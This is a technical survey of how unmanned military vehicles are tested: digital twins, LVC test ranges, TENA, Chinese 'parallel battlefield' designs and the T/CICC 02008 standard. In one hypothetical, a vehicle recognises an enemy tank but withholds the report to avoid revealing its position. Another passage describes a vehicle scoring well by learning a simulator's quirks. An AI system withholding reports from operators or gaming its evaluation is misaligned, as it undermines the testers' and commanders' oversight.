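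Imitating a vehicle's recorded decisions is a weaker basis for testing than copying its weights. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded decisions involve unusual obstacles, and the imitation gets all 100 wrong and the rest right. It agrees with the vehicle 99 per cent of the time but is useless for the cases testers care about most. In situations the vehicle has never met, the two may differ for reasons that the records do not show. A vehicle that learns in the field should therefore upload its new weights as well as its actions, if the radio link allows.

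An exact copy of the software still needs realistic input. If number 7's camera is dusty and the simulated one is clean, the same program may stop for a bush in one case and drive through it in the other. The twin therefore needs models of each sensor, including its defects, and of the surroundings it senses. Zhong and colleagues built digital models of terrain and other surroundings into their platform for the same reason. Banerjee and colleagues allow a twin to include part or all of a test range, and *Digital twin battlefield* (Xiong and Li, 2025) extends the idea to whole battlefields.

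Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology worked on keeping the surroundings up to date. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twin-Enabled Online Battlefield Learning with Random Finite Sets*, give an unmanned ground vehicle's twin three separate models, covering the state of the battlefield, the vehicle's motion and its sensors. The twin has to estimate what is nearby from sensors that miss some objects and report others that do not exist. A random finite set treats the number of objects as unknown, along with their positions. The usual calculation spreads a density *D(x)* over the map, and the expected number of objects in an area *A* is

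*N = ∫ D(x) dx, taken over A*

For instance, if the density over a small wood adds up to 2.3, the best estimate is two or three objects. One missed detection lowers the figure without removing an object from the map. This handles uncertainty about how many objects there are and where they are, but someone still has to decide what kinds of object the sensors should report.

### When and how to update the twin

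The Beihang group's most detailed work is on updating digital twins. In *A Lifelong Learning Method Based on Event-Triggered Online Frozen-EWC Transformer Encoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the twin is a neural network that learns from old records and then from live data. To save computation, it retrains only when a trigger condition is met. The group tested the method on real flight data from a four-rotor drone.

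A network that learns only from today's data may forget how the drone flew last month. EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, is a standard remedy. It trains the network to minimise

*new error + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²*

where *θᵢ\** is the old value of a weight, *θᵢ* is its new value, and *Fᵢ* measures how much the weight mattered for the earlier data. The number *λ* sets how strongly the network holds on to the past. If it is too high, the twin ignores a bent propeller. If it is too low, one windy afternoon can distort the model of ordinary flight.

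Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution of Hybrid Data-Physics Equipment Digital Twin Using Meta Learning*, keep a physical model and train a network to predict its error:

*prediction = physical model + learned correction*

The group first trains the network on historical data with Reptile, a method that looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to new data. The twin checks its accuracy over a fixed period. When the error grows too large, it retrains the correction and resets some weights at random, which can help a network keep its ability to learn. This newer method is more complete, but the group tested it on a simulated robot, so the drone study is better evidence of how updates work with real sensors.

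Both methods react only to errors that have already appeared. Suppose engineers install new obstacle-avoidance software in number 7 on Monday, and the vehicle spends the week on an empty road. Its movements still match the twin's predictions, so nothing triggers an update, and on Friday the twin is still running the old software. A software change should therefore trigger an update regardless of the error. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes keeping a twin consistent with a changing system as a significant challenge, particularly when engineers used different methods to build the model and the functions that rely on it. For example, a fault detector trained on the old model's output may raise false alarms after an update.

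Automatic updates can also hide the faults that testers are looking for. If number 7 begins to brake late because a valve is sticking, the twin's predictions will be wrong at first, which is a useful warning. After retraining, the twin predicts the late braking and the warning disappears. Testers should record each mismatch and look for its cause before updating the twin.

Testers also need to freeze the twin during a series of runs so that every run uses the same model. After an update, they could repeat a random sample of the old runs. If 20 out of 500 now end differently, about 4 per cent of the earlier results are probably out of date, and the testers can decide whether to repeat the rest.

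Retraining a digital twin doesn't help if its model cannot represent what changed. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of 3D printing, notes that a mismatch is inevitable when engineers can neither include a factor in the model nor infer it from the sensors. For example, if a camouflage net wraps around a vehicle's axle, an updating twin may attribute the drag to a weak engine. Its predictions might then be quite good on a flat road but badly wrong when the net jams the wheel.

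In *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models*, Amad, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) present CALM-DT, a digital twin designed to make new factors easier to add. It is a language model that receives descriptions of the system and relevant past examples with each request, so users can add a variable without redesigning or retraining it. They report that it performs competitively with existing twins. For number 7, an operator could add a sentence about the net, and the language model might draw on general knowledge of what happens when fabric catches in machinery. Someone would first have to inspect the underside of the vehicle to find the net, and testers would have to check the model's predictions against a real axle.

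## Test ranges that join live, virtual and constructive elements

A range that joins live, virtual and constructive (LVC) elements lets simulated machines and real ones hundreds of kilometres apart take part in the same engagement. It has to let many real and simulated vehicles detect, avoid and shoot at one another in real time, whereas a digital twin usually represents a single vehicle.

Suppose a trial has three participants. A real drone flies over the range, running its own decision software. A crew sits in a helicopter simulator 300 kilometres away. The enemy is an air defence unit, made up of a radar and a missile launcher that exist only in a computer. The drone has to find the radar and send its position to the helicopter crew, who try to destroy it before the launcher shoots the drone down. The engagement might run like this:

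1. The drone radios its position to a control centre 20 times a second.
2. The control centre places a copy of the drone in a virtual battlefield, alongside the helicopter and the air defence unit.
3. The simulated radar detects the copy, and the launcher fires a simulated missile.
4. A program works out the missile's path and decides whether it hits.
5. The control centre sends the result to the real drone and to the helicopter crew.

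### A shared clock and a shared map

The participants' clocks have to agree closely. In *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*, a 2017 proposal from the army's armoured forces academy in Beijing, Dong, Guo and Wang call for mixed systems that can handle weapons flying at Mach 5 or more. At Mach 5, about 1,700 metres a second, a difference of a tenth of a second between two clocks produces a 170-metre discrepancy in a missile's position.

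Computers usually compare clocks by exchanging messages. If computer A sends a message at *t₁* by its own clock, B receives it at *t₂* and replies at *t₃*, and A receives the reply at *t₄*, then B's clock is ahead by about

*[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2*

With times of 0, 12, 13 and 15 milliseconds, B is 5 milliseconds ahead if both messages took equally long. If the first took 9 milliseconds and the reply took 5, B is only 3 milliseconds ahead. Network delays also vary from moment to moment, which engineers call jitter. *Algorithm of simulation time synchronization over large-scale nodes*, from Beihang University, gives jitter as the reason nobody can estimate the delay reliably.

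*Research on Strong Real-time Synchronisation Algorithm for LVC Co-simulation* (Li, Sun and Liu, 2025) limits the effect of late messages by taking the median of recent readings of the difference between clocks. If five readings are 2.1, 2.0, 9.7, 2.2 and 2.1 milliseconds, the average is 3.6 but the median is 2.1. The method also corrects for drift, since a clock that gains 20 microseconds a second will be 1.2 milliseconds fast after a minute. In the paper's experiments, it kept simulations synchronised to within a millisecond, in which time a Mach 5 missile moves less than two metres.

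Simulations also have to agree on the order of events, so that a launcher destroyed at noon does not fire a second later. Under the High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard for linking simulations, each simulation can wait until no earlier event can still reach it. The time to which it can safely advance is

*L = min (Tⱼ + Δⱼ)*

where *Tⱼ* is the current time in another simulation, *Δⱼ* is the minimum notice that simulation gives before an event, and the minimum covers all the other simulations. If the helicopter simulator has reached 10.0 seconds and gives 0.2 seconds' notice, and the missile program has reached 10.4 and gives 0.1, the radar can advance to 10.2.

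A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air while a slow simulator catches up, so *Time Synchronization Scheme of Cyber-Physical Systems for Military Training Systems*, a Korean study by Hong, Lee and colleagues, proposes a gateway that keeps events in causal order between HLA simulations and live equipment. The live side uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard for sending data in real time.

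Maps cause less obvious errors. The drone's satellite receiver may give its height above a mathematical model of the Earth, while the simulator measures height above sea level, and the two can differ by tens of metres. A simulator that treats the ground as flat will also get heights wrong by about 71 metres at a distance of 30 kilometres, because the Earth curves. And if the virtual terrain lacks a real ridge, the simulated radar will detect a drone that the ridge would hide.

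### Late and missing messages

Accurate clocks let the control centre work out how old a message is, but they don't remove the delay. A drone's position might take 200 milliseconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 10 metres in that time. Software can project the drone's path forward, and Dong and colleagues propose doing this when messages go missing. Their program fits a smooth curve to the drone's recent positions, extends it, and counts the missed updates.

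The curve cannot predict a turn that begins just after the last message. If the drone then accelerates sideways at *a*, after *t* seconds the projection is wrong by

*e = ½at²*

If *a* is 5 metres per second squared, the error reaches 5 metres after 1.4 seconds, or 28 missed updates. Testers who could tolerate an error of no more than 5 metres would set the limit at 28 missed updates.

Beyond the limit, Dong and colleagues replace the missing vehicle with a computer-generated one. If the real crew regain contact, they can drive to an agreed place and rejoin; otherwise, the computer-generated vehicle continues to the end. This is sensible in training, where the other participants still need someone to fight. It would be a serious problem in a test of the drone, because every decision after the switch comes from a model of the drone. Testers would need to mark that period in the record and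 exclude it when they judge the drone.

### Seeing and being hit

A real drone's camera cannot photograph a radar that exists only in a computer, but testers can feed the drone artificial sensor data instead. *MIXED-SENSE* (2024) uses this method in a framework for testing drones against attacks that use false data. Motion-capture equipment tracks a real drone, a simulator calculates what its sensor would detect, and a wireless link sends the result to the drone.

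Tracking, simulation and transmission all take time. The framework's developers therefore measure the total delay, *T_total*, and add a constant, *T_c*, to match the delay of the real sensor:

*T_total + T_c ≈ T_sensor*

If the artificial data take 55 milliseconds and the real sensor takes 80, the developers add a 25-millisecond delay. This fixed delay can correct the average but cannot remove variation, and it doesn't help if the artificial data are slower than the real sensor. Timing matters a great deal for equipment that makes its own decisions, because a drone that receives its picture late may react late for reasons unrelated to its software.

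Dong and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing what to simulate. They use real ground for weapons whose crews aim directly at the target, and generally use simulators for weapons that fire at unseen targets, since an artillery crew shooting over a hill never sees the target anyway. The rule is practical, but it helps little with a drone whose main job is to recognise things by sight.

The trial also needs suitable levels of detail. A program built to simulate a whole division might treat the air defence unit as a point with a 40 per cent chance of shooting down anything in range. Flying low or turning away from the missile would then make no difference, so the trial could not show whether the drone's evasive tactics work. But modelling everything in fine detail would be a huge job. Dong and colleagues estimate that a simulated digitised division has seven or eight levels of command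 and 300 types of equipment.

When a simulated missile hits a real drone, the simplest response is to order the drone home, just as aircraft "destroyed" in the US Air Force's Red Flag exercises in Alaska have to leave the fight. Partial damage is harder to imitate. The control centre can switch off a camera or restrict the drone's turns, but testers don't want to break a real wing in flight. A trial can therefore show what the drone does before the hit, and perhaps how it manages without a camera, but it gives little evidence about how the drone's software would fly a badly damaged aircraft.

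### TENA and the logical range

The US Department of Defense built the Test and Training Enabling Architecture (TENA) so that engineers would not have to solve all these problems again for each trial. The Test Resource Management Center's *TENA Overview* (2024) describes three core parts: object models that define the data participants share, middleware that carries the data between them, and a repository that stores software and definitions for reuse. With a common object model, for example, every program can read a drone's position in the same format.

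Engineers use TENA to assemble a logical range, a group of facilities in different places that work together as one range for a particular event. The Test Resource Management Center's *Test and Training Enabling Architecture (TENA)* explains that the center standardises an object definition only after it has worked in real range tests. This is slower than writing a standard first, but it excludes definitions that look tidy but fail in use.

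Chinese engineers have borrowed openly from TENA. *Design of Virtual Range Architecture* adds high-performance computing, which its designers thought TENA supported poorly, and tests the result in a scenario where a missile attacks a fighter. Du and Tan (2021), in *Design of LVC Simulation Test Middleware for SaaS*, adapt TENA's remote method invocation, which lets a program on one computer run a function on another. A control program could use it to get the number of missiles left in a simulated launcher. Cai, Qing and Xie (2020), in *Research of Joint Simulation Platform Supporting Interoperability*, write that Josim, a platform for weapons testing and training, follows what "the advanced countries did".

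### Three Chinese designs

Dong and colleagues sum up their parallel training framework as "one space, two networks, three parallel layers". The space is a virtual battlefield that stays synchronised with the real one. One network carries the organisers' instructions and the collected data, and the other carries the forces' tactical messages. The layers contain real equipment, crewed simulators, and computer-generated forces. The virtual battlefield calculates fire and damage and sends the results to the real vehicles.

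Dong and colleagues cite TENA as a model for their framework, which uses similar middleware, with gateways and adapters that let existing systems join without being rebuilt. They say the framework also follows ACP, but it does so only loosely. They count the real equipment, as well as the simulators, among the artificial systems. They treat the virtual battlefield as the computational experiments, even though they describe a single exercise and vary no factors from run to run. The framework is a training proposal without results, although they call the theory a "milestone".

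The platform at ASN UAV Test Jingbian, a drone-testing company in Shaanxi province, is further along. *Design and Implementation of a Joint Simulation Test Platform Based on LVC*, by Xue and Pan, describes working software with three parts. Tools plan, run and analyse tests. A support system holds the network, middleware, models and databases. Interconnection agents translate between the platform and the range's existing equipment, which may use anything from Ethernet to a serial cable to send data.

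Before a trial, testers choose the equipment and models and store the plan in a database. The platform then sends the plan to each participating computer, starts the computers together, and records the data they exchange. Xue and Pan build their middleware on DDS and do not mention TENA when they describe the design. Their combination of middleware, shared models and adapters resembles TENA, but engineers could have arrived at it independently, since most systems that link old equipment need something similar.

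Xue and Pan put the platform's capacity at "dozens to millions of entities" and say that its way of adjusting data quality greatly reduces network traffic compared with standard DDS. They report no measured delay and no trial with a stated number of participants. The number of entities alone is also a poor measure of capacity, because a million simple dots on a map would be much easier to run than a thousand drones with working sensors. The platform is best regarded as a prototype whose performance is unknown.

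*Design and Application of Logical Range Framework Based on Digital Twin* (Chen, Dang and colleagues, 2023) combines a logical range with digital twins of the range's own radars, cameras and other instruments, so that staff can watch the condition of equipment at several sites. The team also wants twins to learn how single-use items behave and sometimes to be used in their place.

Each instrument connects through a small program called a proxy, which must have an identity number and an equipment type, and must be able to collect data, send data and interpret instructions. Engineers can then add a new radar, real or simulated, by writing or reusing a proxy, without changing the main system. The team cites a paper on TENA when it explains joint testing, and its logical range follows the same idea, but the team built the proxies and the data system itself.

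The team tried the system in a flight test that linked three ranges in different regions. The equipment included two simulated radars, a simulated positioning instrument, four cameras and two inertial navigation units. The system collected data from all three sites, showed the equipment's status as it changed, and could replay the test afterwards. Chen, Dang and colleagues say that it improved efficiency and reduced costs, but they give no figures for either, and they do not report how long data take to reach the display. Data pass from the instrument to a proxy, then through a cloud database and a message system to the display. This is probably fast enough for noticing that a camera has failed, but may be too slow for deciding whether a missile has hit.

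### Joining up scattered ranges

More recent Chinese work focuses on sharing resources between separate facilities. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), at an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, write in *Integration Construction of LVC Resources in System Joint Test Environment* that test environments are scattered and poorly shared. They built middleware to connect real equipment, simulators and different simulation programs, and tried it in a typical combat scenario. Zhang, Wang and Zheng (2024), a second group at the institute, propose a scheduling method in *Dynamic Scheduling Method for Cross-Domain LVC Muti-modal Test Resources*. It describes every resource in a standard form, lists them all in a shared pool, and assigns them according to the task and which resources are free.

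A good test needs more than connected systems. *A Mapping Method from Experimental Scenario to Experimental System Scheme* (Sun, Wu and Liu, 2025) finds that test systems often lack an overall scenario based on operational needs, and proposes working from the combat mission to the equipment required. *Interoperability Model and Application of Military Training System* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines levels of cooperation between real and virtual systems and applies them to a case of drone reconnaissance. *Development and Prospect of LVC Simulation Technology in Military Training* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review by PLA researchers, calls LVC a core method of modern training and equipment testing. But it bases its account of the current technology on the US military, and lists common standards among the work still to do.

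American testers have published more about the tests they have run. *ATEC accelerating Multi-Domain Operations virtual testing capabilities* (Grubb, 2025) reports that in October 2023 the US Army's test command linked more than 60 live systems, virtual assets and simulations in seven scenarios, and turned raw data into charts in under a minute. JMETC, the Pentagon's programme for distributed testing, reports cutting the time needed to plan, run and analyse a test from months or years to weeks or months, and aims to reduce it to hours or days. None of the three Chinese designs comes with a comparable figure for time saved.

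### What procurement notices reveal

Purchases could be better evidence than designs, but the main open study of them largely sets aside the categories where range equipment would most likely appear: robotics, autonomous vehicles, engineering, education and training. That study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and concentrates on command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

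The study describes no request for an LVC range, but it does describe requests for simulation software. One was for a platform to simulate social engineering, or tricking people into revealing secrets, and another was for a model of how information spreads through online networks. A third was for software that supports reinforcement learning and lets people or programs give feedback on simulation models used for scheduling. The PLA also asked for a way to test encryption designed to resist quantum computers. These requests suggest that the PLA buys simulation for several purposes, but they provide very little information about how it tests weapons.

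Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of experiments and prototypes. A network connecting several ranges would probably cost more and take longer, and the PLA might order it from a state-owned defence company without publishing a notice. The study also cannot establish whether the PLA adopted what it requested.

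### Scale, danger and the simulated enemy

LVC has clear advantages for the drone trial. Testers can set one real drone against 50 simulated launchers, when few ranges could assemble that many real ones, and nobody fires a real missile near a crew. The simulated unit can also switch on its radar at the same moment in every run, although the wind and the helicopter crew's decisions will still vary. *Science and Technology Enablers*, a work on military training, adds that live events are expensive and that environmental rules restrict them.

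Live test sites are expensive. In a procurement notice, Xi'an Jiaotong University offers up to 1.4 million yuan (about 23,000 yuan a day) for 60 days' use of an urban test site and support services. The site must be at least five kilometres deep and include streets and at least three usable buildings. Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing can add simulated opponents to a site like this, but the real vehicle still needs physical streets to drive on.

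The Jingbian platform can run faster than real time when everything is automatic, but a trial with a real drone cannot, because the drone moves at its normal speed. LVC therefore does little to help testers cover a large scenario space.

The harder limit is the accuracy of the simulated enemy. If the simulated launcher fires at the drone in 40 out of 100 flights, and the model gives each missile a 30 per cent chance of hitting, the trial will record about 12 shoot-downs. If the real missile hits 60 per cent of the time, the figure should be about 24. Another 100 flights would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because the error is in the missile model. Although the real drone makes the whole trial look convincing, it provides evidence only about itself, including its engine, its radio and the decisions it makes from the information it receives.

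That evidence can include behaviour that nobody specified in advance, which is an advantage over pure simulation. A real drone may meet a flock of birds that was not in the test plan, and testers can see how it actually reacts. But the simulated radar will not detect the birds, and the helicopter crew will not see them, unless someone has modelled them. Testers who also want unplanned behaviour from the enemy could put a real radar crew on the range, but they would lose some of the scale that the simulated unit offers.

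## Simulated battlefields for testing unmanned systems

Some Chinese military researchers want a simulated battlefield, which they call a parallel battlefield (平行战场), that testers would keep, correct and reuse as the equipment and the enemy change. By contrast, engineers who link a real drone to a simulated radar usually set up the trial for a single event.

In 2019, *Parallel Battlefield Test based on ACP Method* applied ACP to operational testing, apparently for space equipment. It starts from the premise that neither performance tests nor in-service assessments show how effective equipment would be in a real battle. For example, a performance test can measure a communications satellite's data rate, and an in-service assessment can count its faults over a year, but neither includes a serious attempt to jam it. The paper proposes building an artificial military system, planning experiments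 on it and running it alongside the real one, so that physical and computed trials make up for each other's weaknesses.

The abstract proposes a framework and does not mention a trial. Although it calls this a new type of test "carried out by our army", the phrase probably refers to operational testing in general, which was fairly new to the PLA.

### Physical, virtual and cognitive battlefields

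*Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an unmanned system's whole life. Dong Zhiming and Guo Qisheng, two members of the team, also wrote the 2017 proposal for parallel training. The new design keeps that proposal's virtual battlefield, which stays synchronized with a real one, but uses it to repeatedly evaluate and upgrade equipment.

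The physical battlefield contains the real vehicle, the ground and the weather. The virtual battlefield contains their digital copies and can add forces that the range lacks. The cognitive battlefield seems to correspond to the mental world in Fei-Yue Wang's division of reality into physical, mental and artificial worlds, so it would cover what the vehicle and the people involved perceive, believe and decide. Suppose a vehicle drives past an enemy tank without reporting it. A record of its internal judgements, like the logs in the left-turn test, might show whether it misclassified the tank as a lorry or recognised it and withheld the report to avoid revealing its own position.

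The design also includes contests between red, the PLA's own side in Chinese exercises, and blue, the enemy. Engineers use the results to improve their models. A learning vehicle that trains only against the latest blue tactic may forget how to beat an earlier one, and the two sides can then keep cycling through the same tactics. *Transfer Learning Method from Parameter Scene to Physical Scene* (2024), a study involving the China North Artificial Intelligence & Innovation Research Institute, addresses this by storing past strategies and using them as opponents in later training. Its agents start on a small map and progress to one measuring 2 km by 2 km.

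The same study gives a concrete version of another part of Liu and colleagues' design, the transfer from simulation to reality. It trains a driving policy *π* under many settings *λ* of the motion model, and looks for the policy with the highest average score:

*J(π) = E_λ [ E_τ [ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ]*

Here *τ* is one run under a given setting, *r* is the reward for taking action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*, and *E* means an average. Suppose the setting is the grip of the ground. A fast policy scores 20 on slippery ground, 90 on ordinary ground and 100 on good ground, while a cautious one scores 70, 80 and 84. Engineers who trained only on ordinary ground would choose the fast policy. Across all three, the cautious policy averages 78 and the fast one 70, and the cautious one is probably safer in a real vehicle, because nobody knows the ground's grip exactly. The method protects only against errors in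 the settings that engineers vary.

Human-machine cooperation matters because the operator is part of the system under test. A vehicle that needs the operator's permission to leave a road may do well if the answer comes in two seconds but badly if it takes nine. Liu and colleagues also include control shared between the cloud and the equipment, which would let a data centre do the heavy computing while the vehicle makes urgent decisions itself. The last part is an assessment on several measures, with an analysis of how much confidence the results deserve.

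If engineers train a vehicle in the virtual battlefield and testers then assess it there, the vehicle may score well because it has learned the simulator's quirks, such as sentries that never look behind them. The 2024 study partly avoids this by training in a simplified scene, checking the policy in a separate digital environment and then moving to a physical one. Testers using a parallel battlefield should likewise withhold some terrain and opponents from the people who train the vehicle.

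### One vehicle through the cycle

Suppose an unmanned vehicle has to scout a village and report any armoured vehicles, while blue tries to jam its radio and destroy it. With invented numbers, a cycle on Liu and colleagues' lines might go like this:

1. Surveyors scan the range, and engineers put a copy of the vehicle, running software version 1, into the virtual battlefield. The copy climbs a wet slope at 4 metres a second and the real vehicle manages 3, so they correct the copy.
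2. Blue practises against the vehicle until its tactics stop improving. Testers then run 2,000 virtual missions, and the vehicle completes 1,600, or 80 per cent. In 300 of the 400 failures, it had lost radio contact and stopped in the open to wait for orders.
3. Testers pick 30 missions at random and repeat them with the real vehicle and a real operator against the simulated enemy. The vehicle completes 21, or 70 per cent.
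4. They also repeat some of the failures on purpose. The real vehicle stops in the open too, so the fault is not a quirk of the simulation.
5. They report both success rates, with the uncertainty in each.

Sampling error in the 2,000 virtual missions is less than two percentage points either way. The 95 per cent range for the 30 real missions is much wider, from about 52 to 83 per cent. The virtual result of 80 per cent lies inside that range, but a result of 55 per cent would too, so the real missions are only a weak check on the simulation.

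Engineers now write version 2, which makes the vehicle drive back to cover after five seconds without a signal. Testers repeat the same 2,000 virtual missions against the same blue tactics, and version 2 completes 1,780. It succeeds in 260 missions that version 1 failed, but fails in 80 that version 1 completed, because it sometimes reverses into a stream. Testers can see these gains and losses only if they compare the two versions mission by mission. They should then take the real vehicle back to the range to repeat some of the 260 missions, some of the 80 and some that both versions completed.

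Blue also needs to retrain against version 2, since a real enemy would notice the change. Suppose blue learns to shell the places where the vehicle hides, and version 2's success rate falls from 89 per cent to 82. Each version has now faced an enemy trained to beat it, and the improvement has shrunk from nine points to two, which could easily be luck. The retest against the old enemy shows the effect of the software change, but the retest against the retrained enemy is a better guide to whether the change will be worth much in a war.

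A retrained blue force is useful only if it is a competent opponent. *Method for Testing and Evaluating Intelligence Level of Virtual Forces* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nine-level scale for grading simulated forces.

### Battlefields for air defence and command

Other researchers use similar names for systems with different purposes. Three papers in a 2025 issue of the Chinese journal *Air & Space Defense* discuss the digital parallel battlefield (数字平行战场). *Research on Construction Method of Digital-Intelligent Parallel Battlefield for Air Defense* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) presents one for air and missile defence, intended for research, combat, testing, practical operation and training. It links real and simulated forces through a live-virtual-constructive (LVC) architecture. The simulated forces' behaviour is based partly on written rules and partly on data, which should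 make them less predictable than a script and easier to control than a purely learned opponent.

A central feature is multi-branch simulation, which starts from one situation and follows many possible continuations. Wang and colleagues use the branches to produce and compare plans, but testers could also use them to study a failure. If a real vehicle gets stuck 12 minutes into a mission, testers could copy its situation at minute 11 into the virtual battlefield and run 200 continuations. Getting stuck in 150 of them would mean the fault lies mostly in what the vehicle does after minute 11, while getting stuck in only two would mean that the real failure was bad luck or that the simulation is missing something.

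Xiong and Li's digital twin battlefield is mainly a tool for commanders. They argue that existing combat simulations are slow to assess the situation and cannot update their physical models. Their four-layer design starts with a model built offline from historical data, then corrects it with live data as it runs. They contrast this with a wargame, where users load the battlefield data before play begins.

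| Design | Main purpose | Data | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel battlefield | Testing and improving unmanned systems throughout their lives | Physical trials and simulated contests | The equipment and the models both change between rounds |
| Digital parallel battlefield for air defence | Research, combat, testing, practical operation and training | Real equipment, simulators and simulated forces | Users can reconfigure the software and branch from the current situation |
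| Digital twin battlefield | Helping commanders decide | Historical records, then live data | Live data correct the model during use |
| Ordinary wargame | Playing out a plan | A single load before play | The model stays fixed during play |

These differences affect how well each design suits testing. A model that changes every minute helps a commander, who wants the newest information. But testers comparing two versions of a vehicle would have to freeze Xiong and Li's battlefield during the runs, as they would the twin of a single vehicle.

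### Scattered construction and high cost

People who build these systems acknowledge problems in the field. Qian, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Thoughts and Explorations on the Construction of Digital Parallel Battlefield*, compare existing capabilities with what users need and sum up the problem as scattered construction, difficult sharing and high cost (建设散、共享难、成本高). These complaints are connected. If five institutes each build their own models of the same 40 weapons, someone pays for 200 models. Connecting every pair of institutes then takes ten translation programs, whereas a common format would need only one per institute. Zhang and colleagues, at the same institute as Qian, add that coordination across domains, such as air and land, is poor.

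The institute, the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, co-sponsors the journal, and Qian and colleagues received funding from the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. They propose a better architecture, so they have some interest in describing the present one as inadequate. But their criticism is probably accurate, because Liang and colleagues made much the same complaint about swarm testing in 2020, and the range engineers at China Electronics Technology Group made it about test environments in 2024.

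Common standards could reduce the duplication. The China Ordnance Society (COS) issued one, *Construction of Land Battlefield Simulation Environment Based on Metaverse*, in November 2025. The company that proposed it, 中兵智能创新研究院, appears to be the same North China institute that took part in the transfer-learning study. The standard calls for builders to compare each 3D model with a laser scan of the real object, compare simulated movement with records from real equipment, and have military experts adjust the key parameters. The simulated enemy has to vary its tactics with the situation instead of following a script. The standard does not specify how closely a simulated tank has to match the real one.

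The standard is also written more for training than for testing, and a few of its rules would suit testers badly. Tactical simulations have to run in real time, so 2,000 runs of a 20-minute mission would take almost 28 days on one copy of the system. Running 100 copies at once, which the standard's section on mass experiments would allow, would cut that to under seven hours. Dynamic data, including movements and AI decisions, must be kept for at least 30 days. A team that kept to this minimum and received a software update three months later would have no earlier data to compare it with, unless it could reproduce the old runs exactly. The version numbers that the standard requires would help with that.

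The rule on confidence is less convincing. Users who insert a simulated event into the battlefield have to label it with a level of confidence, and the example given is "simulated data, 90 per cent confidence interval". But a confidence interval describes the uncertainty in an estimate, so it has no clear meaning when applied to a made-up event such as an explosion.

### What T/CICC 02008 requires

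Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the testing of unmanned swarms and found unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (T/CICC 02008-2025), a standard from a learned society called the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), addresses some of these problems. It took effect on 29 September 2025 and, like other society standards in China, is voluntary. It covers groups of drones, ground vehicles and boats, and its drafters include universities, drone companies and the China Flight Test Establishment. Its rules on temperature, vibration and electromagnetic compatibility come from national standards for small civilian drones, but its test tasks include jamming, surrounding a moving target and judging an enemy's intentions.

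Testing has three stages, and a group of unmanned vehicles must pass a review after each before moving on. The digital stage simulates everything, including the vehicles, their sensors, the terrain, the weather and the radio environment. Testers add sensor noise, lost data and problems such as disguised targets or several threats acting together. In the hardware-in-the-loop stage, real control computers and communications equipment receive simulated signals, while testers watch for slow responses and overloaded processors. In the physical stage, real vehicles perform tasks on a range. Testers cover a satellite antenna, unplug a sensor, blow air at a drone with portable fans, and order one member to drop out of the network to see how the rest recover.

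The tests must be able to cover groups of 2 to 8 machines, 9 to 20, and more than 20. They must also cover communication delays from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, loss of satellite navigation and the failure of group members. The outdoor range needs airspace measuring at least 2 kilometres by 2 kilometres and up to 500 metres high, as well as woods, hills, a mock town and a stretch of water.

Testers must cover at least three combinations of weather and light: clear by day, rain at dusk and fog at night. This minimum requires few trials, but the results are hard to interpret. If a group fails only in fog at night, testers cannot tell whether the fog or the darkness caused the failure. Adding fog by day and a clear night would separate the two effects but require two more sets of trials.

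The standard is more exact about records. Testers log each machine's position, speed, battery voltage and processor load, the raw data from its sensors, its replies to commands, every change of plan, and the delay and loss on its radio links. A reference system separate from the machines' own navigation has to measure their positions to within 5 centimetres horizontally with satellite corrections, or 10 with radio beacons. No more than 1 per cent of the data may be missing, and the machines' clocks must agree to within 10 milliseconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 20 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, so for fast machines, clock differences can cause larger errors than the position measurements. Testers would do well to aim for the 1 millisecond that the standard requires of the timing equipment.

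Simple ratios turn these records into scores. The target detection rate, for instance, is

*targets correctly detected / targets actually present*

A group that finds 18 of 20 vehicles scores 90 per cent even if it also reports 50 bushes as vehicles, so testers of armed systems would need to count false detections as well. Recognition of an enemy's intentions is harder to score, because somebody has to decide what the enemy intended. The standard allows later analysis, expert judgement or reliable intelligence to settle this, and on a range testers could ask the people playing the enemy.

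T/CICC 02008 shows signs of haste. Its table of records for target recognition defines "targets correctly recognised" as the total number of targets present, which, read literally, would give every system a perfect score. The definitions seem to have shifted by a row. The standard also sets no minimum number of runs and no passing score for a review, although a companion standard covers evaluating effectiveness. Two laboratories could therefore both follow T/CICC 02008 and disagree about whether the same group should move on to physical trials.

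CICC describes the three stages as a closed loop, but they mostly run in one direction. The standard does not require engineers to correct the simulation after physical trials or to retest a group after a software change. It does require the final report to compare each score across the stages. If a group detects 95 per cent of targets in simulation, 93 per cent with real processors and 70 per cent on the range, the large drop on the range suggests a problem with the simulated sensors or surroundings. Liu and colleagues' cycle needs this kind of comparison, and engineers could reasonably use CICC's three stages within each round of it.

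### Which designs have reported trials

The 2019 paper proposes a framework. Liu and colleagues support their 2025 architecture with a feasibility analysis and recommend how to implement it, but their abstract mentions no trial. Xiong and Li present a concept and an architecture and discuss the technologies needed. *Design of Intelligent System Test Environment Architecture Based on Data Evolution* (2025), by Du, Deng and colleagues from the Academy of Military Sciences, sets out what a test environment for intelligent systems should be able to do and describes an architecture designed around its data. Wang and colleagues are further along and report that they have finished developing their air-defence system. They conclude that it can support equipment tests, but their abstract names no weapon tested with it and gives no measure of its accuracy.

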